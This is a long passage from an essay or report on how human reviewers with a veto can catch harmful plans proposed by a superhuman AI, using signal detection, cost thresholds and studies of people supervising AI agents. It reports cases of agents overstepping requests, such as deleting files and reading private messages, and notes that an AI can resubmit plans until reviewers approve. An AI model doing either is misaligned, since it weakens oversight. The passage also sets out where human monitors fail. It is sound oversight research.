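Giving less weight to remote harms makes sense when people judge a person, since someone who could not have foreseen a harm deserves less blame for it. But reviewers with a veto are deciding whether something should happen. Once the document describes the harm, everyone can foresee it, and the number of steps should matter only if it makes the harm less likely. Suppose the salt affects people only if four causal links hold, and each has an 80 per cent chance of holding if the previous ones do. The chance of the harm is then 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. Reviewers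 can reasonably treat this as less bad than a certain harm, but they should not discount it again because it feels remote.

Someone may still think, as Warren Quinn did, that using people as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. That distinction depends on the purpose the harm serves rather than its causal distance, since a plan can use people as a means through a very long causal chain or harm them as a side effect in a single step.

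### The case of chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that turned out to damage the ozone layer, show how hard it can be to foresee a harm. Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks had killed people. In 1930 the American engineer Thomas Midgley presented a replacement to a meeting of chemists by inhaling it and blowing out a candle, which showed that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. The new gas was also extremely stable. The harm ran through six links:

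1. The gas leaks from refrigerators and, in later decades, comes out of spray cans.
2. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks it down, so it spreads around the world and builds up.
3. Air currents carry it to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms.
4. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone and then gives it up to a free oxygen atom, which leaves the chlorine ready to attack again. In chemical notation, Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂, and then ClO + O → Cl + O₂. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 molecules of ozone in this way.
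5. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground.
6. More people get skin cancer and cataracts.

A well-read reviewer in 1930 could have known that refrigerators leaked, that ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light, and that a researcher had recently produced skin tumours in mice with ultraviolet lamps. But nobody knew that the leaks could affect the ozone. Establishing the third and fourth links in the chain required measurements of how the gas absorbs ultraviolet light and an understanding of how chlorine behaves in the stratosphere. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland put these together in 1974.

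A reviewer who didn't know that chemistry could first have raised a useful objection at the second link. If nothing destroys a gas and factories keep making it, the amount in the air must grow. Molina and Rowland estimated that the gases would last between 40 and 150 years. With a lifetime of 100 years and constant releases, the air would contain about 33 years' worth after 40 years. If releases then stopped, about 61 per cent of that gas would still be there 50 years later. Nobody knew where the gas would end up, and a reviewer who understood this buildup could have found that out by asking.

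Reviewers would have struggled to turn that answer into a veto, because stability was the gas's main attraction. Rejecting every stable chemical would have kept poisonous refrigerants in people's kitchens. In the early 1970s James Lovelock detected one of the gases in air over the Atlantic, using an instrument he had invented in 1957. Even this evidence of a build-up did not alarm him, and he wrote with two colleagues that it posed "no conceivable hazard". Rowland heard about the measurements and asked what would eventually happen to the gas.

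In 1930, manufacturers would have done better to use the gas in refrigerators, where it replaced something dangerous, but to keep it out of products that release it on purpose until somebody had found out where it went. This would have reduced the damage without requiring anyone to predict it.

In 1930, almost anyone could have judged, without knowing any chemistry, whether it was acceptable to give people around the world skin cancer for the sake of more convenient spray cans. But nobody could ask reviewers that question, because the intermediate steps linking spray cans to skin cancer were not yet known.

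### Mapping the chain in the river plan

Organisers can draw the causal chain in five steps, before they ask for any verdict on the plan.

1. Start from everything the plan adds or moves, such as water, salt and fertiliser. Ask where each goes next until it breaks down, leaves the basin or builds up somewhere. If nobody knows, record that as an open link.
2. Work backwards from what people depend on. For drinking water, ask what could make a well unusable, and then what could cause that.
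3. Write each link as a separate claim, with its delay. Wherever something builds up, state how much flows in and out each year, and continue the calculation past the end of the plan.
4. Ask reviewers to write down, before any discussion, which links they can assess and from what experience. Then let them discuss the chain in groups of about four. Mark every link that no reviewer can assess.
5. Ask each reviewer for a moral judgement of the end point alone.

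The table applies this to the salt.

| Link | What a reviewer would need to know | Who can assess it |
|---|---|---|
| New irrigation leaves more salt in the soil, because crops take up the water and leave most of the salt behind | How salty the river water is and how well the fields drain | Farmers and soil scientists, within a few seasons |
| Water draining through the soil carries salt into the groundwater | The layers of soil and rock under the whole basin | A hydrologist can judge the direction; no reviewer can judge the timing |
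| Salty groundwater reaches the wells | How groundwater will flow for decades under 3,000 changes | No reviewer |
| People lose their drinking water | Whether pipelines or treatment plants could replace the wells | Water engineers and local residents |
| End point: 2 million people have no drinking water from year 25 | What it would mean to live there | Every reviewer |

The organisers can check the second and third links by drilling test wells or consulting hydrologists from outside the panel, while the reviewers answer the question in the last row. The reviewers should not vote on those two links, because all nine would be guessing about groundwater and a majority would make their guesses look like knowledge.

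Once reviewers decide how much risk is morally acceptable, they may not need to know exactly how likely the harm is. Suppose hydrologists can only put the chance of the salt reaching the wells between 5 and 80 per cent. If reviewers would accept no more than a 1 per cent chance of 2 million people losing their water, they can stop the plan without a more precise estimate. If they would accept 20 per cent, their verdict depends on a more precise estimate that nobody can yet give, and the organisers have to wait for better evidence.

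To check whether causal distance is weakening the objection, organisers can ask reviewers to judge two versions of the same outcome. In the first, the water authority closes the wells in year 25 to benefit farmers elsewhere. In the second, the wells close because of the salt. Both versions give the same probability, number of victims and benefits. Reviewers who object strongly to the first and weakly to the second should explain why. They might say that the authority takes the water on purpose, which is a moral reason other reviewers can consider. They might also say that the harm is only a side effect of the crops, which may be a moral reason too. But a reviewer who adds that the salt might never arrive is counting the uncertainty twice, because the stated probability already includes it.

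People tracing a plan's effects can miss harms they don't think to ask about, and AI systems can help to list the questions. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, compared criteria that philosophers and language models wrote for judging moral analyses. In one case, an AI running a global climate system must decide whether to release cooling particles immediately, which would prevent deaths in a heatwave but, early evidence suggests, may disrupt the monsoon. The philosophers' criteria included whether the AI has a duty to inform people about the dilemma and how its decision would affect public trust, which the model, DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, left out. But only the model's criteria included whether the effects could be reversed, how to monitor them, and whether to release fewer particles or treat only some regions while preparing emergency plans for agriculture.

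For tracing physical harm, the model's additions look more useful, because they connect the monsoon to people's food. In the wider comparison, which covered 100 cases and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 criteria that only models wrote and 2,542 that only philosophers wrote. Most of the models' advantage came from points about practical steps, reasoning and uncertainty. The two sides were nearly even on consequences, harms and benefits, with 917 criteria that only philosophers wrote and 878 that only models wrote. The comparison used cases in which the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own, so it does not show how often each side would miss a harm in general.

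It does suggest that neither people nor AI systems should draw the causal chain alone. Organisers can ask reviewers, outside experts and several AI systems to list the links separately, so that nobody's first idea limits the others, and then investigate every link that appears on any list. The wells would then be investigated even if only one person asked where the salt goes.

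## Measuring how often reviewers catch bad plans

Reviewers may approve a harmful plan or stop a good one even when they can see the whole causal chain. The *hit rate* is the share of harmful plans that reviewers veto, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of good plans they veto. The *base rate* is the share of submitted plans that are harmful. Suppose an AI submits 200 plans, 20 of them harmful, and reviewers veto 12 of the harmful plans and 9 of the good ones. The base rate is 10 per cent, the hit rate is 60 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent.

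A hit rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who vetoes every plan catches 100 per cent of the bad ones. Psychologists call this kind of task signal detection, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the idea to people who monitor AI systems. It distinguishes whether the signs of trouble are available to a person from whether the person notices them. When reviewers miss a harm that the document leaves out, the organisers need a better document, but when the document describes the harm and nobody objects, they need different reviewers or more time.

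### Planted plans and past plans

In a real review nobody knows which plans are harmful, so organisers need test plans that they already know to be harmful or harmless. Many airports test screeners in a similar way, by projecting stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto images of real luggage. This trains screeners and identifies those who miss too much. But *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) warns that some of the projected images look unrealistic. A screener who learned to recognise the fakes would score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

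Organisers can create a harmful test plan by having a specialist add a harm to a plan that seems sound, then checking that the altered plan still satisfies every formal constraint. A separate group, told about the harm, should judge each altered plan, and the organisers should keep only those that nearly everyone in the group condemns. Each reviewer then reads either the original or the altered version, so that differences in style do not reveal which plans were altered. The organisers must also make sure that nobody carries out an altered plan if the reviewers approve it.

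Some of the planted harms should be omissions, like the missing salt in the river plan. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The other seven were all deletions of information. People may not have this weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study in which doctors checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors, but only a quarter to a third of each.

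Planted plans contain only harms that somebody thought of, but past plans can also include harms that nobody foresaw. In 1930, for example, no specialist would have thought to plant damage to the ozone layer in a proposal for a new refrigerant. Organisers can set aside some of the old project records they collected for training reviewers, remove names and dates, and conceal the outcomes. If a reviewer recognises the case, the organisers should discard that reviewer's verdict.

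As in training, the collection has to include plans that turned out well, because failures alone cannot give a false-alarm rate. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 incidents involving AI agents from two public repositories. Such incidents could supply harmful cases for a panel that reviews agents, but the repositories are far from complete. One had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six appeared in both.

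People devised nearly all past plans, so these are probably easier to follow than a superhuman plan. Organisers should therefore report results for past and planted plans separately, and an AI should help write some of the planted ones.

### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose reviewers stop all 100 of the planted plans. If their true miss rate were 3 per cent, they would still have a 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, chance of doing so. At 95 per cent confidence, the organisers can therefore rule out only miss rates above about 3 per cent. Medical researchers use the same calculation when no patient in a trial suffers a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the upper limit on the rate as roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, provided there are more than 30. To rule out miss rates above 1 per cent, reviewers would have to stop 300 planted plans without a miss.

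Most panels could not review even 100 harmful plans. At a week per plan, that would take almost two years, and an equal number of good plans would take as long again. With 20 harmful plans, the estimate is much less precise. If reviewers stop 13 of them, the hit rate is 65 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 41 to 85 per cent. Adding reviewers does not solve this, because if nine people read the same 20 plans, we would learn more from their 180 verdicts about those nine people but little more about other plans.

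The share of harmful plans in the test also matters. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people searching X-rays of luggage catch a smaller share of threats, and raise fewer false alarms, when threats are rarer, for example in 2 per cent of images rather than 50 per cent. A test in which half the plans are harmful will therefore probably exaggerate the hit rate if harmful plans are rarer in real use.

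*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. It reanalyses an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1 per cent of them on average, even though they knew the proportion. Taking the majority verdict of seven people did not help and seemed to make misses slightly more common. Majority voting can amplify a shared tendency to miss harms, just as it amplifies the effect of wording.

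Organisers could copy the true base rate in their test, but if one plan in 50 is harmful, they would need 5,000 plans to include 100 harmful ones. A second experiment by Epping and colleagues suggests an easier approach. On a platform where people label medical images, they mixed images with known answers into a stream of unlabelled ones, and labellers got feedback on the known images. A fifth of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells in both conditions, but labellers missed fewer of these when half of the known images were cancerous than when a fifth were. Organisers can similarly keep planting harmful plans in ordinary reviews at a fixed rate and measure how many the panel catches. Reviewers then work under the same conditions whether a plan is real or planted, though they will probably also stop more good plans.

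Planted plans cannot show the base rate directly, because the organisers choose how many to plant. They can estimate it from the share of real plans that reviewers veto:

base rate = (share vetoed − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

If the hit rate is 60 per cent, the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent and reviewers veto 7 per cent of real plans, the estimated share of real plans that are harmful is (7 − 5) ÷ (60 − 5), or 3.6 per cent. If the false-alarm rate is 7 per cent instead, the estimate falls to zero. When harmful plans are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can make the estimate useless.

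### What people stop when they supervise AI agents

The closest evidence comes from people supervising present-day AI agents. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 US residents who did not work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day on which it proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the request, which Yan calls overreach.

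One group of 34 people, who had to allow or deny every action, blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach and allowed 94.1 per cent of the required actions. If overreach is treated as harmful and required actions as good, the hit rate is about 60 per cent and the false-alarm rate about 6 per cent. The average combines very different results for one action and the other six.

| Action beyond the request | Approvals out of 34 |
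|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 (88%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 (35%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 (35%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 (35%) |
| Read private messages | 12 (35%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 (32%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 (21%) |

The airport call accounts for almost a third of all the approvals of overreach, and without it the hit rate would be about 68 per cent. The call looks helpful, costs nothing and fits the rest of the trip. Yan did not ask people why they approved it. They may not have noticed that nobody had asked for the call, which would be a bad sign for an intuitive veto, since harmful plans can look helpful too. Or they may have noticed and not minded, in which case it is hard to call their approval a mistake. Not minding is a less convincing excuse for the third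 of the group who let the assistant permanently delete a document that the user had not asked it to touch.

People also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Another group in Yan's study set standing rules for the assistant, and most chose to have it ask them each time. In 56 cases, the assistant asked about a kind of overreach that the person had said before the simulation it should never commit, and the person approved it in 24 of them. Yan cannot tell whether they had reconsidered or given in. Organisers can at least have reviewers write down, before reading a plan, what they would never accept, and then compare this with their verdicts.

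The study has several weaknesses as a guide to hit rates. The day was imaginary, so nobody could lose money or privacy. People in the group of 34 spent about eight seconds on each decision. Yan, rather than the participants, decided what counted as overreach. Only seven actions were overreach, so a different selection could easily have produced a different rate. Those seven made up 39 per cent of the actions, which is probably much more than a real user would meet. Yan later added people to the standing-rules group without random assignment, which weakens comparisons between groups but does not affect the figures for these 34.

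A second experiment found similar rates. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from an AI agent, half of them unsafe. In one example, the agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, but it has filled the file with data that the user said not to share. Volunteers who saw only a short description of the next action stopped 45 per cent of the unsafe requests and 8 per cent of the legitimate ones. Those who also saw the user's instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps stopped 68 per cent of the unsafe requests and 13 per cent of the legitimate ones. The extra information seems to have helped volunteers catch many more unsafe requests, though they also stopped a few more legitimate ones. Only 20 people used each display, and Hossain and colleagues warn that people may become less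 careful when unsafe requests are rare.

### Confident mistakes

Reviewers can miss an error and still be confident in the work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks missed. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's bill but ignored them. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

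In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the automatic checks, so laziness does not explain most of these failures. But in 23 cases they only did a general check, such as running the supplied example again, and in five they looked for a plausible problem that was not there. In another five they produced evidence of the defect but did not see what it meant. They also recognised four defects that they could not fix. A reviewer with a veto only has to recognise a problem, so the figure closest to a hit rate is about 45 per cent.

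People were nearly as confident about the defects they missed as about those they fixed. How thoroughly they said they had checked, compared with their own other answers, was a better indicator of whether they had caught a defect. Sixteen participants each fixed one silent defect and missed another, and on average they rated their checking almost one point higher on a five-point scale for the defect they fixed. Organisers should ask each reviewer what they checked and how thoroughly, and give little weight to how sure they feel.

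Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the effect may be much weaker than it looks. Success rates also ranged from 8 to 75 per cent across tasks, which is another reason to test a panel on many kinds of harm.

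### What wears reviewers down

A panel's hit rate can fall after the organisers measure it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue from earlier research that overseeing AI gradually damages the abilities it requires. People who approve one request after another stop paying attention, and people who face more information than they can absorb fall back on quick impressions. They tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, especially if they see it before forming their own view. Over the years they also lose skills they no longer practise. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when in a hurry.

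Reviewers who read one plan a week should suffer less from repeated prompts than someone who approves an agent's every step. But a plan with 3,000 coordinated changes can easily overload them, and relying on AI could seriously weaken their skills. A dam operator who has let an AI schedule releases for ten years may no longer sense that a proposed release is dangerous.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors and responding to a missed one with a break, a change of duties or retraining. They would also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and have people regularly do the underlying work without AI. They admit that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may try to improve their measurements instead of their reviewing. For example, reviewers who know they are being timed can leave a document open without reading it to make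 the review look longer.

### Applying these rates to a superhuman plan

Hit rates of 40 to 75 per cent probably overstate how often human intuition would catch a harmful plan made by a superhuman AI. Yan's participants judged ordinary actions with obvious effects, such as buying a lounge pass with the price shown on the screen. In the river plan, the harm is 25 years away and the document does not mention it. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* could test the code as often as they liked, but reviewers cannot test the river plan by running the basin for 40 years first. Harmful cases were also common in all these experiments.

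In other ways the figures may be too pessimistic. An unrequested call to an airport goes beyond the request but wrongs nobody, and a programming error need not feel morally wrong to anyone. People might object much more reliably to a plan that forces farmers off their land, if they can see that it does so. Some of the programmers said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher, and reviewers of a real plan would have days rather than seconds. Whether rates like these justify a veto depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. To get figures for their own panel, the organisers have to plant serious moral wrongs, stating some openly and leaving others for the reviewers to work out.

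## Setting the threshold when a missed disaster costs more than a false alarm

A veto that misses four harmful plans in ten can still be worth keeping if a disaster is much worse than a lost opportunity. Organisers can work out when this is true from five numbers. They get the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F by testing the reviewers, but have to estimate the base rate p of harmful plans. L is the loss from carrying out a harmful plan instead of blocking it. C is the loss from blocking a good plan and doing whatever people would do instead. L and C need the same unit, such as lives or money, so that L/C is the number of good plans worth giving up to prevent one disaster.

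### When an unreliable veto is worth keeping

The organisers can approve every plan, reject every plan or let reviewers decide. The average loss per plan is:

- pL if they approve everything, because every harmful plan goes ahead
- (1 − p)C if they reject everything, because they lose every good plan
- p(1 − H)L + (1 − p)FC if reviewers decide, because reviewers miss some harmful plans and block some good ones

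The veto costs less than approving everything when pHL is greater than (1 − p)FC. It costs less than rejecting everything when p(1 − H)L is less than (1 − p)(1 − F)C. Rearranging these gives the range in which the veto beats both blanket policies:

(1 − p)F ÷ pH < L/C < (1 − p)(1 − F) ÷ p(1 − H)

In Yan's experiment, people who approved an AI assistant's actions one by one had a hit rate of 0.596 and a false-alarm rate of 0.059. If reviewers of superhuman plans do equally well and one plan in 100 is harmful, following their verdicts is better than approving every plan when a missed disaster is more than 99 × 0.059 ÷ 0.596, or about 10, times as bad as a false alarm. Following them is also better than rejecting every plan when a missed disaster is less than 99 × 0.941 ÷ 0.404, or about 230, times as bad.

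Out of 10,000 plans, these reviewers would stop about 60 of the 100 harmful ones and 584 of the 9,900 good ones, so only about 9 per cent of their vetoes would be correct. The table gives the total loss for three values of L/C, counting each blocked good plan as one unit.

| L/C | Approve everything | Reject everything | Let reviewers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 9,900 | 786 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 4,624 |
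| 1,000 | 100,000 | 9,900 | 40,984 |

Reviewers veto about 10 good plans for every harmful one, so their vetoes are worth obeying only if a disaster is worse than losing 10 good plans. They approve about 230 good plans for every harmful one, so their approval is worth trusting only if a disaster is less bad than losing 230 good plans.

The argument that a disaster would be far worse than a missed opportunity supports an intuitive veto, but in this example only up to a ratio of about 230. Beyond that, the 40 harmful plans the reviewers miss do more harm than all the good plans do good, and the organisers should reject everything. If some plans could kill everyone in the basin, the ratio might be in the millions. The organisers would then need far better reviewers or less dangerous plans before they carried out any.

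A veto that carries no information doesn't help, however high the stakes. Suppose reviewers stop 30 per cent of harmful plans and 30 per cent of good ones. Because H equals F, both limits become (1 − p) ÷ p, which is 99 here, and no range is left between them. Approving everything is better if a missed disaster is less than 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and rejecting everything is better if it is more than 99 times as bad.

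Reviewers do damage if they are more likely to stop good plans than harmful ones. This could happen if the good plans look strange, as AlphaGo's move 37 did, while the harmful ones look familiar and generous. Suppose reviewers stop 5 per cent of harmful plans and 10 per cent of good ones. Approving everything is then better than using their veto if a missed disaster is less than 198 times as bad as a false alarm, and rejecting everything is better if it is more than 94 times as bad. These ranges overlap, so at least one blanket policy is always better than the veto. Even a panel that tested well could end up doing worse than a blanket policy if the AI can keep resubmitting a plan until the panel likes it.

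The range also changes with the base rate. It runs from about 0.9 to 21 if one plan in ten is harmful, and from about 99 to 2,300 if one in 1,000 is. The upper limit is always about 24 times the lower one, because that factor depends only on H and F. Organisers who know the base rate only to within a factor of 100 therefore can't be sure at any ratio that this veto beats both blanket policies. They can widen the range only by finding reviewers who are better at telling harmful plans from good ones.

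Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient, send the patient home or order a test first. Pauker and Kassirer calculated the range of disease probabilities in which an imperfect test is worth doing, as *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* explains that if a patient very probably has tuberculosis, a negative result still leaves the disease likely enough to treat, so the doctor should skip the test. With L/C at 100, the equivalent limits for Yan's reviewers are about 0.1 and 2.3 per cent. If more than 2.3 per cent of plans are harmful, even a plan that a reviewer has approved is too dangerous to carry out.

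### Moving the threshold

These limits apply to reviewers who keep their present threshold for vetoing a plan, but the organisers can ask them to change it. Suppose each plan causes a reviewer some unease. Harmful plans tend to cause more than good plans, but the two groups overlap, so a reviewer who vetoes at the slightest unease catches more harmful plans but also blocks more good ones.

Signal detection theory separates the threshold from *sensitivity*, which is how far apart the two groups lie. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the usual measure, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For Yan's figures, d′ is 0.24 − (−1.56), or 1.8. The measure assumes that unease follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups.

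Two reviewers who are equally good at telling harmful plans from safe ones can have very different hit rates if one objects more readily. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) reports that eight Dutch radiologists each caught between 51.5 and 75.0 per cent of breast cancers. Those who referred more women for further tests also tended to catch more cancers, with a correlation of 0.75, while months of experience had almost no correlation with the number caught. Some of what looked like skill was therefore probably a lower threshold for referral. Organisers who chose reviewers by hit rate alone might pick the most suspicious people.

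The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy. In a model where C is the loss from stopping a good plan and L is the loss from allowing a harmful one, reviewers should stop a plan when its probability of being harmful is greater than C ÷ (C + L). If a disaster is as bad as losing 100 good plans, that threshold is about 1 per cent.

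The next table shows how the best threshold changes for reviewers with Yan's d′ when one plan in 100 is harmful. The losses are again for 10,000 plans.

| L/C | Harmful plans stopped | Good plans stopped | Loss at this threshold | Loss at the original threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 1.5% | 790 | 988 |
| 100 | 82% | 18% | 3,650 | 4,624 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 65% | 7,860 | 40,984 |

When a missed disaster counts as 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, reviewers who keep their original threshold do much worse than a policy of rejecting every plan, which has a total loss of 9,900. With a far lower threshold, they do about a fifth better than that policy, though they block nearly two-thirds of the good plans.

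The last row is also the least certain. Yan measured one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, and the rest of the table is calculated from the bell curves. A harmful plan that causes no unease, as the river plan may, will pass at any threshold that lets good plans through.

Organisers can find a threshold without assuming bell curves by asking reviewers to rate their unease about planted plans from 0 to 10, calculating H and F for each possible cut-off, and choosing the cut-off with the lowest average loss. This is more practical than asking reviewers to stop any plan with more than a 1 per cent chance of harm, because few people can tell a feeling of 1 per cent from one of 3 per cent.

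### Smoke detectors and evolved caution

A panel can be right to veto plans even if nine out of ten of its vetoes turn out to be wrong, provided that a false alarm does little harm compared with a missed disaster. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) uses this reasoning to explain why the body's defences, such as pain, coughing and anxiety, so often respond when there is no threat. Suppose an animal burns 100 calories by fleeing from a lion and loses 10,000 if the lion attacks. If fleeing always works, the animal should run from any noise with more than a 1 per cent chance of coming from a lion.

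Nesse concludes that 99 per cent of such responses will be false alarms, but this is true only of noises exactly at the threshold. Some noises are much more likely to come from a lion, so fewer than 99 per cent of all the animal's flights would be false alarms. For the same reason, a threshold of 1 per cent does not mean that 99 per cent of a panel's vetoes will be wrong.

The principle applies when responding does little harm and failing to respond does a lot. A reviewer who stops a plan to repaint the dams is in roughly the animal's position, but stopping a plan to end floods is different because people may drown as a result.

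Haselton and Buss (2000) argue in *Error Management Theory* that human judgement evolved with the same asymmetry, and that where one kind of mistake was repeatedly worse for our ancestors than another, people evolved to lean towards the less serious one, even if they made more mistakes overall. In an example from Johnson et al. (2013), people sometimes mistake a stick for a snake but rarely do the reverse.

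Haselton and Buss tested the idea on courtship. They predicted that women would underestimate men's willingness to commit, because trusting a man who then left once did women more harm than doubting a sincere one. Among 217 students, women gave men's avoidance of commitment an average rating of 4.52 on a seven-point scale, while men gave it 3.96. The difference fits the theory but does not show that the women were wrong, since the men may have underestimated how much men avoid commitment.

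If the theory is right, reviewers start with thresholds that suited older dangers. They may be quick to suspect poison or betrayal but slow to worry about an irrigation schedule, regardless of how much harm each could do today. The organisers should therefore base the threshold on what is at stake in the plans under review, rather than assume that reviewers' natural caution is about right.

McKay and Efferson also distinguish cautious behaviour from biased belief. An animal could run from a noise while correctly judging that it is probably the wind. Organisers likewise need both accurate judgement and cautious action. If reviewers exaggerate a danger to be safe, and the organisers then apply a low threshold to those ratings, they count the harm of a missed disaster twice and block more good plans than that harm justifies.

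### Giving several reviewers a veto each

Organisers can also catch more harmful plans by letting any one of several reviewers stop a plan. If five reviewers are each as accurate as Yan's participants and make mistakes independently, the chance that all five miss a harmful plan is 0.404⁵, or 1.1 per cent, so the panel's hit rate is 0.989. A good plan gets through only if nobody objects, so the panel's false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.941⁵, or 0.262.

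With five reviewers, the range in which the veto beats both approving and rejecting every plan moves up to where a missed disaster is between about 26 and 6,800 times as bad as rejecting a good plan. Fewer than 4 per cent of the panel's vetoes would be correct, but at a ratio of 1,000 it would cut the loss on 10,000 plans to the equivalent of about 3,670 rejected good plans, compared with 9,900 for rejecting everything. Five reviewers do better than one whenever the ratio is above about 51. Below that, the harm from extra false alarms outweighs the benefit of catching more disasters.

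Shared biases can undo most of this gain. In Yan's study, 30 of 34 people approved the assistant's unrequested call to the airport. Five people with the same tendency would all approve it about 53 per cent of the time, even if they judged it separately. Calculating the panel's miss rate for each of the seven unrequested actions and then averaging gives 8 per cent instead of 1.1 per cent. If the false-alarm rate stays the same, the upper limit falls from about 6,800 to about 910. The airport call accounts for almost all of the difference, so the exact figure means little, but it shows that one shared bias can greatly raise a panel's miss rate.

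Breast screening offers a test on real decisions. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 screening examinations in the Netherlands. Two radiologists read each one without knowing the other's opinion, and either could call the woman back for more tests. Within about two years, doctors had diagnosed cancer in 866 of the women. The first readers had caught 616 of these cancers and missed 250. Equally good second readers whose mistakes were independent of the first readers' would have caught about 178 of the 250, but the actual second readers caught 82.

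Some of the missed cancers may have started growing after the examination, so no reader could have seen them. Similarly, reviewers cannot see a harm that a document leaves out, and adding more reviewers does not help.

The second reader also raised false alarms from 2,312 to 2,842, about 6.5 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found, compared with 3.8 per cancer for the first reader. Coolen and colleagues still favour two readers, though they mention research suggesting that some small cancers would never have made the patient ill. A panel's organisers can calculate the same ratio for each reviewer they consider adding, and stop adding reviewers when the extra false alarms per extra hit exceed L/C.

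A different kind of reviewer may help more than another of the same kind. In the study by Duijm and colleagues, one radiologist caught 63.9 per cent of cancers on average. Adding a second radiologist raised this to 68.8 per cent when either could refer the patient. Adding two radiographers, who take the images, instead of the second radiologist raised it to 75.2 per cent. The comparison is not entirely fair because the second radiologist could sometimes see the first one's opinion and the radiographers referred more women. All four readers together caught only 76.9 per cent, compared with the roughly 98 per cent that four independent readers as good as the first would have caught.

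Blind spots also limit how large a panel should be, because extra reviewers eventually add false alarms but almost no hits. Suppose one harmful plan in five looks fine to everyone, and reviewers spot the others independently, with each person's overall hit rate still at 0.596. Five reviewers then catch about 80 per cent of harmful plans, and the useful range runs from about 32 to 360. Twenty reviewers also catch about 80 per cent, but they block 70 per cent of the good plans, and the useful range shrinks to between 87 and 147.

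Planted bad plans can reveal a blind spot that reviewers share. The reviewers' confidence is unlikely to reveal it, given what Dissanayake and colleagues found with programmers. If five reviewers together stop far fewer of the planted plans than expected from their individual hit rates, they share a weakness, and the organisers should replace some of them with people from another background.

### The precautionary principle and its critics

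The precautionary principle holds that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof that it will happen. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) distinguishes weak and strong versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak one, under which lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein accepts the weak version, since people reasonably buy smoke alarms without expecting a fire. An intuitive veto fits this version well because it lets reviewers stop a plan without proving it harmful.

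The precautionary principle also has stronger versions. Under the World Charter for Nature of 1982, activities should not proceed when people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998 puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. By definition, nobody fully understands a superhuman plan, so the Charter's rule would exclude all such plans. In the cost model, rejecting every plan is the right policy only when L/C is above the upper limit, but the Charter's rule applies at any ratio.

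Sunstein mainly objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including doing nothing. A country that gives up nuclear power for fear of an accident may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. In the river basin, the AI's plan might ruin the drinking water, but without it the floods will continue. A rule against any course that might cause serious harm would prohibit both adopting the plan and rejecting it.

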